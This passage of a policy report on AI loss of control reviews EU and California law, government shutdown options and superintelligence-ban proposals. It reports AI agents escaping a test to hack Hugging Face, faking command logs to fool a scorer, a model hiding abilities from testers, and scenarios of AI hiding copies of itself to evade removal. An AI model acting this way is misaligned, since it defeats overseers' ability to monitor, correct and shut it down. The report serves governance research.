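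The Code of Practice explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. Signers must assess the risk of loss of control. The Code lists possible sources of that risk, such as a model that deceives people, resists changes to its goals, copies itself or improves other AI systems. Signers should also consider whether a model tends to collude with other models, as seems to have happened on the July message board.

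For each risk, the company works out how harm might come about, tests the model for the relevant abilities and tendencies, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares the result with limits it set in advance, and may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. Before release it sends the Commission a report on this process, and in most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators.

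This is much like a lab's own safety framework, and the company still sets the limits. But a company that sets them carelessly now has to explain them to a regulator that can investigate. It also can't drop the duty to assess loss of control when a rival does, the way Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Until recently, the Commission had little power to check AI models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May 2026 its officials had met Anthropic four or five times about the model Mythos without getting access to it, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand documents from a provider under Article 91 and evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the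 European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% figure that some newspapers mention applies to other offences, such as banned uses of AI.

The Commission first used these powers on 29 August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and sent more than 30 companies questions about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

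### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before telling the public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Code gives signers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July, so it seems to have met that deadline, whether or not the Code applied.

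The Commission was not satisfied with what the companies volunteered, so in October it sent both of them formal questions about the incidents. It now plans to open investigations as early as December, though this could slip to January, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was studying the companies' answers. The Commission has not found any breach of the act.

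Article 2 gives the companies a serious defence, because it exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The July agents were taking a test and mostly ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell, and some legal experts think the act doesn't apply. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't cover a model during testing but do once it gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face.

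That would be a sensible rule, but it is hard to find in the act's text. The exemption doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out. But the act's definition of such tests covers trials that a developer plans in order to collect data, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to reach the internet.

The Commission may have better arguments. Article 55 requires providers to assess the risks of developing a model as well as selling it, and Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption also protects only tests done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the attacking agents, to the public, and if it was already selling Sol in Europe by July, its tests of Sol would not be exempt. This would give the Commission a claim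 over a small part of the attack, and perhaps a way to ask about the rest.

Article 55 already applied in July, but the Commission could not enforce it until three weeks after the intrusion, so OpenAI could argue that it can't be fined for conduct before then.

The dispute could also affect future models, which some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping for internal use only. If the exemption is as wide as the companies' defenders say, a lab could run a model it considered too risky to sell and have no obligations to the Commission until the model got out.

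### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. The year before, he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group that recommended relying on disclosure, as SB 53 does, according to *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In their findings, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose a serious risk and need another law (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

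SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
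- evaded the control of its developer or user

The last item makes loss of control part of the law, though only when it could cause harm on that scale.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) sets out the law's main duties. A developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report before it offers a new model to others, send the state's Office of Emergency Services its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers' assessments must also cover the risks of using models internally, such as a model getting around the developer's oversight, and these developers normally send the state summaries every three months.

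Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control or theft of a model counts as an incident only if it kills or injures somebody. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

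The Hugging Face intrusion did not clearly meet any of these conditions. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Some agents faked records of their commands, which a lawyer could argue was reportable deception. But the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found no tampering in the logs its monitors read. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the hack, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this a mistake.

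Airlines became safer partly because pilots reported mistakes that almost killed people. SB 53 mostly requires AI labs to report incidents only after they cause harm. The agents' escape was the kind of warning a regulator would want to study, but California had no right to hear about it until somebody got hurt.

OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024, has asked the state to change this. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it said developers should have to monitor frontier models in training and testing for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This change closely fits OpenAI's own July accident, but might not cover a model that quietly took over its developer's computers without touching anyone else's.

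Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow its own published framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for it. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost at least $4 million, which is more than the maximum fine for a violation. A European fine of 3% of revenue could be much larger. For Anthropic, which had $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 according to figures Martin cites, it would be about $138 million.

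The attorney general also has no inspectors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that he will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. The law protects employees who assess safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors. It does not protect conversations with an outside evaluator such as METR, and OpenAI's dismissed researchers say such conversations got them into trouble.

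California passed laws in the autumn of 2026 that set up a way to validate AI auditors, and Illinois now requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) also expects how California applies the law to affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

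### Comparing the three

| | White House accord | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six companies that signed | Providers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 calculations | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million |
| Does it bind? | No, though the FTC might act on a broken promise | The act does; signing the Code is optional | Yes |
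| Does it reach models used only inside a company? | Yes, if the company chooses to apply it | Disputed | Yes for risk assessments; incident reports mostly require serious harm |
| Who may halt a model? | Only the company | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market | Only the company |
| What happens after an incident? | The company's own team fixes the problem and reports to its board | Report within days, possible investigation, fine of up to 3% of turnover | Report within 15 days if the incident qualifies, fine of up to $1 million |

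No government in the table has a clear power to stop a lab from training or testing a model on its own computers. The Commission has the strongest power, which is to withdraw a model from sale, but it doesn't cover models that aren't sold. California has a better tool than SB 53 for dealing with OpenAI, because it can go to court if the company breaks the agreement that protects the powers of the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

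### The case for self-regulation

In January and February 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked 24 US experts which measures would best reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Using the Delphi method, the experts rated 11 kinds of measure over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) report in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* that the experts had little confidence in most of the measures, and that their confidence fell over the three rounds. They gave the highest ratings to voluntary safety standards and to rewards for finding and disclosing risks, and the lowest to mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI. They thought a comprehensive federal law was unlikely within five to ten years.

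The study records what experts thought before most of these rules existed. Its political forecast has held up so far, since the federal government chose voluntary arrangements and states went further. The panel's low rating of mandatory audits has held up less well, because it was partly a judgment of feasibility and Illinois has since passed an audit requirement. The experts also answered 18 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and their views may have changed since.

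The panel had some reason to prefer voluntary measures, since the labs know their models far better than any regulator does. Mehta, who used to lead work on responsible AI policy at Google, says many people there are genuinely worried, partly because they see models that the public hasn't seen. He adds that companies need to earn the trust of a sceptical public if they want people to use their products.

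The best evidence for self-regulation may be that the EU and California laws fitted the July intrusion badly. Legislators wrote both laws before anything like it had happened. One may exempt the test, and the other did not require a report. The White House accord, which came two months after the intrusion, addressed unintended hacking directly. Sacks and others also fear that heavy rules would slow American companies, and Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

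Still, legislators can amend a law, and OpenAI has already proposed how to do it. The weakness of a flexible promise is that the company that made it can change it, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

### The case for binding rules

Martin argues that the important question is whether violating safety standards can be made more expensive for a company than slowing down. He writes that a company will move staff and computers from building better models to making them safer only if it expects the extra safety work to be as profitable as more work on capability. The accord doesn't change the expected profit from either. AI companies also have little money for work that doesn't earn it back. Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025, and much of its cash is committed to data centres.

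Some AI executives have asked for binding rules on their own companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most effective way to pace development would be to regulate all American frontier companies, with mandatory transparency, outside audits and evaluators permanently inside each company. Sam Altman said he agreed and promised to let such evaluators in, and Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." When Amodei signed the accord two weeks later, he told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A law would also solve an antitrust problem that the accord may have made worse. Private plaintiffs are already suing the signers for allegedly coordinating to slow AI down, and the signers have now promised to meet and agree on standards. Martin thinks Trump's signature might be read as a sign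 that federal enforcers won't act, but it can't stop private lawsuits.

The nuclear industry's experience after Three Mile Island also supports binding rules. Self-regulation worked there, but the utilities' private institute, which inspected plants, was backed by a federal regulator that could close them. The accord includes similar inspections but no such regulator. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would fill part of this gap by putting a civilian-led federal body in charge of frontier AI. It would also require internal risk management and independent evaluation, much as the accord recommends.

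Binding rules work only if somebody can check that companies follow them. SB 53 is binding, but it provides no inspectors, so like the accord it depends on companies to report their own breaches. The European Commission has more power to investigate and can hire experts. It still has to judge models that few people outside the labs understand, while the American president accuses it of using its technology laws to target US companies.

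Fines also work poorly against a permanent loss of control. A fine can make a company more careful next time, so it suits accidents that people survive. To prevent a permanent loss of control, a rule has to take effect before the model runs. Only the Code's requirement that a company stop when it judges the risk unacceptable is clearly meant to do so. The company makes that judgement itself, and the Commission may not learn of a mistake until the model has escaped. In November 2026, California published recommendations that go further than SB 53, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to an emergency (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

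## What governments could do after control is lost

If rules and safeguards fail to prevent a loss of control, people can learn from the failure only if they can still stop the system and repair the damage. Before 2025, few researchers studied what to do after losing control. Most research since then has been about what governments should prepare in advance, but some has been about what options would remain if an AI system had already spread around the world.

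### Three last resorts

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumed that a rogue AI was spreading worldwide and would soon threaten the survival of the US government or the well-being of people everywhere. He considered only measures that could work globally and that the United States could take quickly on its own.

Governments could detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and circuits. At the peak field strength engineers assume, 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre conductor would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components.

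The pulse might not reach the right computers at that strength. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the field to a tenth, and data centres often have good shielding. The field also weakens with distance from the point below the explosion, staying above three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States that well would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody could learn how much damage the detonations would do without carrying them out.

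Long cables pick up more of the electromagnetic pulse than short ones, so the attack might damage power grids more reliably than computers. People would then lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI, which might restore itself from backups. The attack would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that such an attack may not be viable.

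Shutting down the internet would leave the AI on the machines it already occupied, but could stop it from copying itself to others and coordinating the copies. Vermeer describes three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The internet consists of about 200,000 networks that tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest carriers withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those carriers are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.
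- **Names.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be the easiest part to shut down. But many other computers keep copies of the records, and most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since names exist mainly for people's convenience.
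- **Physical connections.** Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest sites and the most important cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and companies' private networks would still work, however, and disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

A shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and the military. People would still have to find and delete the AI, and coordinate that work without the internet.

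The remaining option is to send specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. He also describes a hunter/killer AI, which would find the rogue AI on each machine and delete it.

Either the vermin or a hunter/killer AI might itself get out of control. Designers could give the vermin a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. A hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as its target to beat it, and any limits that kept it obedient could make it too weak. One advantage is that its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the others, but nobody has built such a system.

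His results are discouraging, but they apply to a narrow case. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, although he thinks they are probably critical to any overall strategy. He also notes that a group of governments that had planned together before a crisis would have more options than the United States acting alone.

### A crisis with no known attacker

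Before a government can choose any of these measures, it has to work out what is attacking it. To test how officials might handle that problem, RAND ran a two-hour exercise four times from spring 2025 with different groups. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

The 50 participants included 17 current or former US government officials, seven of whom had held senior posts. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator played the national security advisor.

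In the scenario, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Participants had to advise the president on a response without knowing who was responsible. The exercise then jumped forward a week, and they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. Participants had to advise the president again, this time without knowing what the agents were trying to achieve.

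Their advice in the opening round depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading |

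The United States could hardly mobilise against China while also asking for its help. Wrongly blaming China for a rogue AI's actions could waste time and even start a conflict with the country whose help mattered most. A rogue AI might leave false clues to delay a response. In the real intrusion of July 2026, Hugging Face worked out within days that its attacker was an AI system, but it still didn't know whose system it was.

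Participants in all four groups wanted the government to get better at tracing such attacks. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They were unsure whether the government could shut down the systems at risk or which ones it should disconnect first.

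Once they knew the attacker was an AI, participants asked for secure communications, backups for essential services and a private channel to Beijing set up beforehand. Some wanted the public to help by destroying machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. Many thought the agents had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

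The exercise shows that experienced officials would start a crisis without some of the basic information they need. It can't show what a real president would do, because most participants were analysts and the designers had decided in advance how far the agents would spread.

### Noticing in time

Any plan has to start with somebody noticing that control has been lost. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that governments and companies had no shared way to recognise a loss of control. Detection relied mainly on companies' own tests and monitoring, and nobody had set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception, the manipulation of users and the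 covert pursuit of misaligned goals. These signs are useful, but a system behaving in these ways would often be trying to hide it.

Outsiders could catch some of what companies miss. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and public-source investigation. It recommends looking for suspicious behaviour in conversations that users publish, for AI systems that connect to unexpected computers, and for systems whose actions don't match their explanations. According to the paper, the most reliable place to look is the traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an escaped agent that relied on such a model would have to contact one of them at every step.

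That would not work for an agent running on a lab's own computers, as the July agents were. The traffic data is also held by the cloud companies, which aren't the organisations that currently watch for AI risks. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public sources alone can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Outside researchers did connect OpenAI's agents to the flood of packages on RubyGems, but only four months after it began.

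### Who could pull the plug

Even if officials knew which system to stop, American law might not let them act quickly. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped control. If its operator refused to shut it down, the government would realistically have to go to court.

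Cutting the power might not work. In two recent cases, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Officials might also be unable to find the building the AI was running in. Colgan and colleagues call disconnection from the grid a weak backstop and criticise current proposals for focusing on who should order a shutdown rather than how to carry it out.

Congress has several such proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in late July 2026, would require developers to slow, suspend or shut down AI systems that threaten catastrophic damage. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the Stop Rogue AI Act would have the federal standards agency write guidelines for controlling agents, and in September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act. None of the emergency-shutdown proposals discussed in Bureau of AI's *Emergency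 AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* had become law by late November.

A broad shutdown power could also do harm. Businesses that depend on a model could lose it overnight, and a false alarm might cause much of the damage that officials feared from the AI. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that many state emergency laws, written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, already let governors suspend regulations and seize private property. The article argues that officials should need objective, verifiable findings before using such powers on AI, and that a lab's own warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny. It notes that several states limited their governors' emergency powers only after the COVID-19 pandemic showed how far those powers went.

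That scrutiny takes time, and the July agents spread through Hugging Face in less than 13 hours. Legislators could deal with much of the conflict between careful review and a fast response by allowing a short halt on limited evidence and requiring stronger evidence to extend it.

### Containing the system and removing it

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes deciding how drastic a response should be by separating accidents, in which systems interact too fast for people to follow, from cases in which an AI deliberately works against people. For accidents he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic switches that stop a process when it passes a set limit. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have similar systems. For an AI that resists, he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps, each kept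 in force until people have confirmed that the threat is gone.

| Severity | Response to an AI that resists | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: up to one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, sending other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1: serious disruption of infrastructure | Shutting down networks and groups of data centres, with help from other countries | Emergency orders from regulators, splitting up national networks, limits on computing |
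| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links between them |

Gruetzemacher suggests taking a more severe step when the damage from the incident exceeds the damage the step would do. This keeps officials from causing a disaster to stop a minor fault. But if they count only the damage so far, they may wait too long, because an AI that was quietly spreading might have done little harm yet. They would also have to estimate what it could do next, which would be very uncertain.

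Containing an AI also doesn't get rid of it. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a program that follows the news and puts the AI back together when reports suggest that governments are lifting their restrictions. People therefore have to remove the threat before they restore normal service, and the longer this takes, the more harm the restrictions do. OpenAI faced a mild version of this problem in July, when its agents got back onto the internet a day after testing resumed.

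### What governments still lack

Governments would need many abilities at once, and they could improvise few of them. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed 65 abilities a government might need in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against a range of imagined crises. They judged that a competent government would generally have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 abilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government missing one might fail.

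These results are rough, since the researchers rated the abilities themselves, each at most twice, and they don't put much weight on the numbers. Their more robust finding is that coordination was useful under almost every strategy they considered. They recommend that governments choose a lead agency for each kind of crisis in advance and check whether officials already have working contacts with labs, suppliers and allied regulators. Such contacts cost little compared with new infrastructure.

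Britain assesses its national emergency capabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues found no named body responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require across departments. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. The researchers compare this with the period from 2008 to 2020, when influenza topped the British risk register but the plans failed to anticipate the symptomless spread of COVID-19.

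The United States has had a National Cyber Incident Response Plan since 2016 and published a draft update in December 2024. Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that the draft ranks incidents from zero to five and reserves the top level for imminent threats to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. The scale could help officials coordinate their response to a rogue AI, but because it ranks incidents by their consequences, it might rate a spreading AI too low until it did harm.

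According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, OpenAI, Anthropic and others are rehearsing scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banking, communications or utilities. The rehearsals also cover how to educate Congress after a major incident. It would be much better for the labs and officials to rehearse together before one happens, since the government would need the labs' knowledge of their models and the labs can't order anyone else's systems to shut down.

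### Failures that people could recover from

The outlook is much better if the failure stays on one company's machines. The company owns the computers, knows where they are and can shut them down without taking anything else offline. OpenAI did this in July, though it took several days and the agents weren't trying to survive. Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify.

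Gruetzemacher also describes a short period after a capable system escapes when it has not yet set up copies elsewhere and still depends on computers that people can find. If it gets past that stage, he expects the problem to grow abruptly. An AI that has left one data centre probably won't be in just two or three, so officials would have to go straight from closing one building to disrupting large parts of the network. Monitoring and a tested shutdown procedure inside each lab are therefore worth far more than their cost suggests.

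Preparation could also let people recover from worse failures. Gruetzemacher proposes building robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from computers that people control, with the check built into the hardware. He also wants power stations to have physical shut-off switches that nobody can override over a network, and to require two people for a restart. These measures wouldn't prevent an AI from escaping, but people could still stop what followed.

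Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics and the limits of computation, so engineers can design defences around things it could not do. Vermeer is therefore hopeful about defences built in advance, but he found little he could recommend doing after a rogue AI had spread.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* is a sympathetic reply. It points out that defences strong enough to stop a superintelligence would also protect against a hostile state or a company that used one to seize power. Hardening would be difficult because engineers would have to protect a great many systems, and a lock that needs two people to open it doesn't help if an AI persuades both of them.

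Preparation also makes leaders more willing to act, because it reduces the harm a shutdown would do. In an invented example, suppose a national network shutdown would cost $500 billion and have a 50% chance of preventing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The shutdown would be worth ordering if officials thought the danger was at least 10% likely to be real, since 10% × 50% × $10 trillion is $500 billion. If food reserves, backup communications and rehearsals cut the cost to $200 billion and raised the chance of success to 80%, that threshold would fall to 2.5%. Prepared officials could act earlier, on weaker evidence, while the system was easier to contain. They would also order more shutdowns over false alarms, which is another reason to make each one cheap and easy to reverse.

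Gruetzemacher expects preparations like these to be politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be true, but he also notes that no country has acted on existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) report in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. If essential services can't run without AI, shutting it down will do more harm, and officials will have a stronger reason to delay doing it.

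## Proposals to slow or ban superintelligence

Governments would find it very hard to regain control of a capable AI system that had already spread, so some people want to keep companies from building one. They accept that no lab, nonprofit or government can currently guarantee safety, and conclude that governments need new powers. Their proposals include a permanent ban under American law, an international prohibition, and a long slowdown in which the United States and China would check on each other.

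### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' one-page summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar by also counting systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

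The bill would ban less capable systems too, if they show any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen describes this part in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company. The traits include the ability to:

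- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions and hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions

The last three appear in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In their first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office), the sponsors said the ban would also cover systems that can subvert shutdown commands, which is the ability most directly connected to loss of control.

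Meanwhile, all work would stop on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the figure the EU uses for its strictest rules. The pause would begin at once and last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build advanced AI and the department's approval before each release. The department could inspect models and order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit their assets.

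These powers would fill the largest gap in existing law by letting a government halt training and internal tests. The bill would have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the July intrusion. It would also make promises like the one Anthropic made in 2023 and dropped in 2026 legally binding. But a department can only halt work it knows about, and OpenAI's own leaders didn't know what their agents were doing in May and June.

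Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the dangers the bill addresses, praised the sponsors but said a more measured approach was needed.

The bill was still in committee in November. Democrats have since won the midterm elections, and Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. President Trump could still veto it. The day before the bill was introduced, he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.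 A British bill also proposes a ban, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

### Whether the ban reaches today's models

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use, and the sponsors' press release supports him. In it, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they say that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list, and either one is enough for a model to be banned. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. The list also includes deception, which covers even more models because almost any chatbot can produce a lie.

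The sponsors would partly accept this. Casar has said the bill would immediately stop AI from developing new AI in place of people, but he has also said it wouldn't pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. To get both results, the new department would have to decide how much deception or acceleration counts. The bill's text makes that hard, because a company that guessed wrong could face criminal charges. Schlangen objects that the penalties apply to recklessness as well as intent, so a manager who ignored signs of a listed trait could go to prison without meaning to build a banned system.

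Legislators have good reason to define a ban by warning signs, since a law that applied only once a superintelligence existed would come too late. Congress took a similar approach in its 1994 assault weapons ban, which identified some guns by their features, and manufacturers responded by selling similar guns without those features. A lab might likewise build a similar model without the listed traits, or a model might hide them, as Astra hid its abilities when testers told it to. Officials can check the limit of 10^25 training operations before training begins, without relying on tests of the model, but computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

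In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and said some Republicans might support it. The bill would target the process that most alarms Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo. It would have to define recursive self-improvement, because the existing bill uses the term once without defining it and labs already rely on AI for much of their research. A limit on computing would be easier to enforce. Kokotajlo's suggestions in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* include requiring a lab to use, for example, 80% of its computing to serve customers and 20% for research and development.

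### ControlAI's international prohibition

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for governments everywhere to prohibit superintelligence. In a June 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion, he argues that no technical solution is in sight for controlling AI vastly more capable than people. He says research on understanding AI systems is falling behind the systems, and cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. He concludes that governments have to stop everyone from building superintelligence, because even if one scientist solved the problem, another company or country could go ahead without using the solution.

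He thinks they could do so because building advanced AI takes a large and visible industry. One American company, Nvidia, designs most of the best chips. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The data centres that train frontier models use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists used free images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

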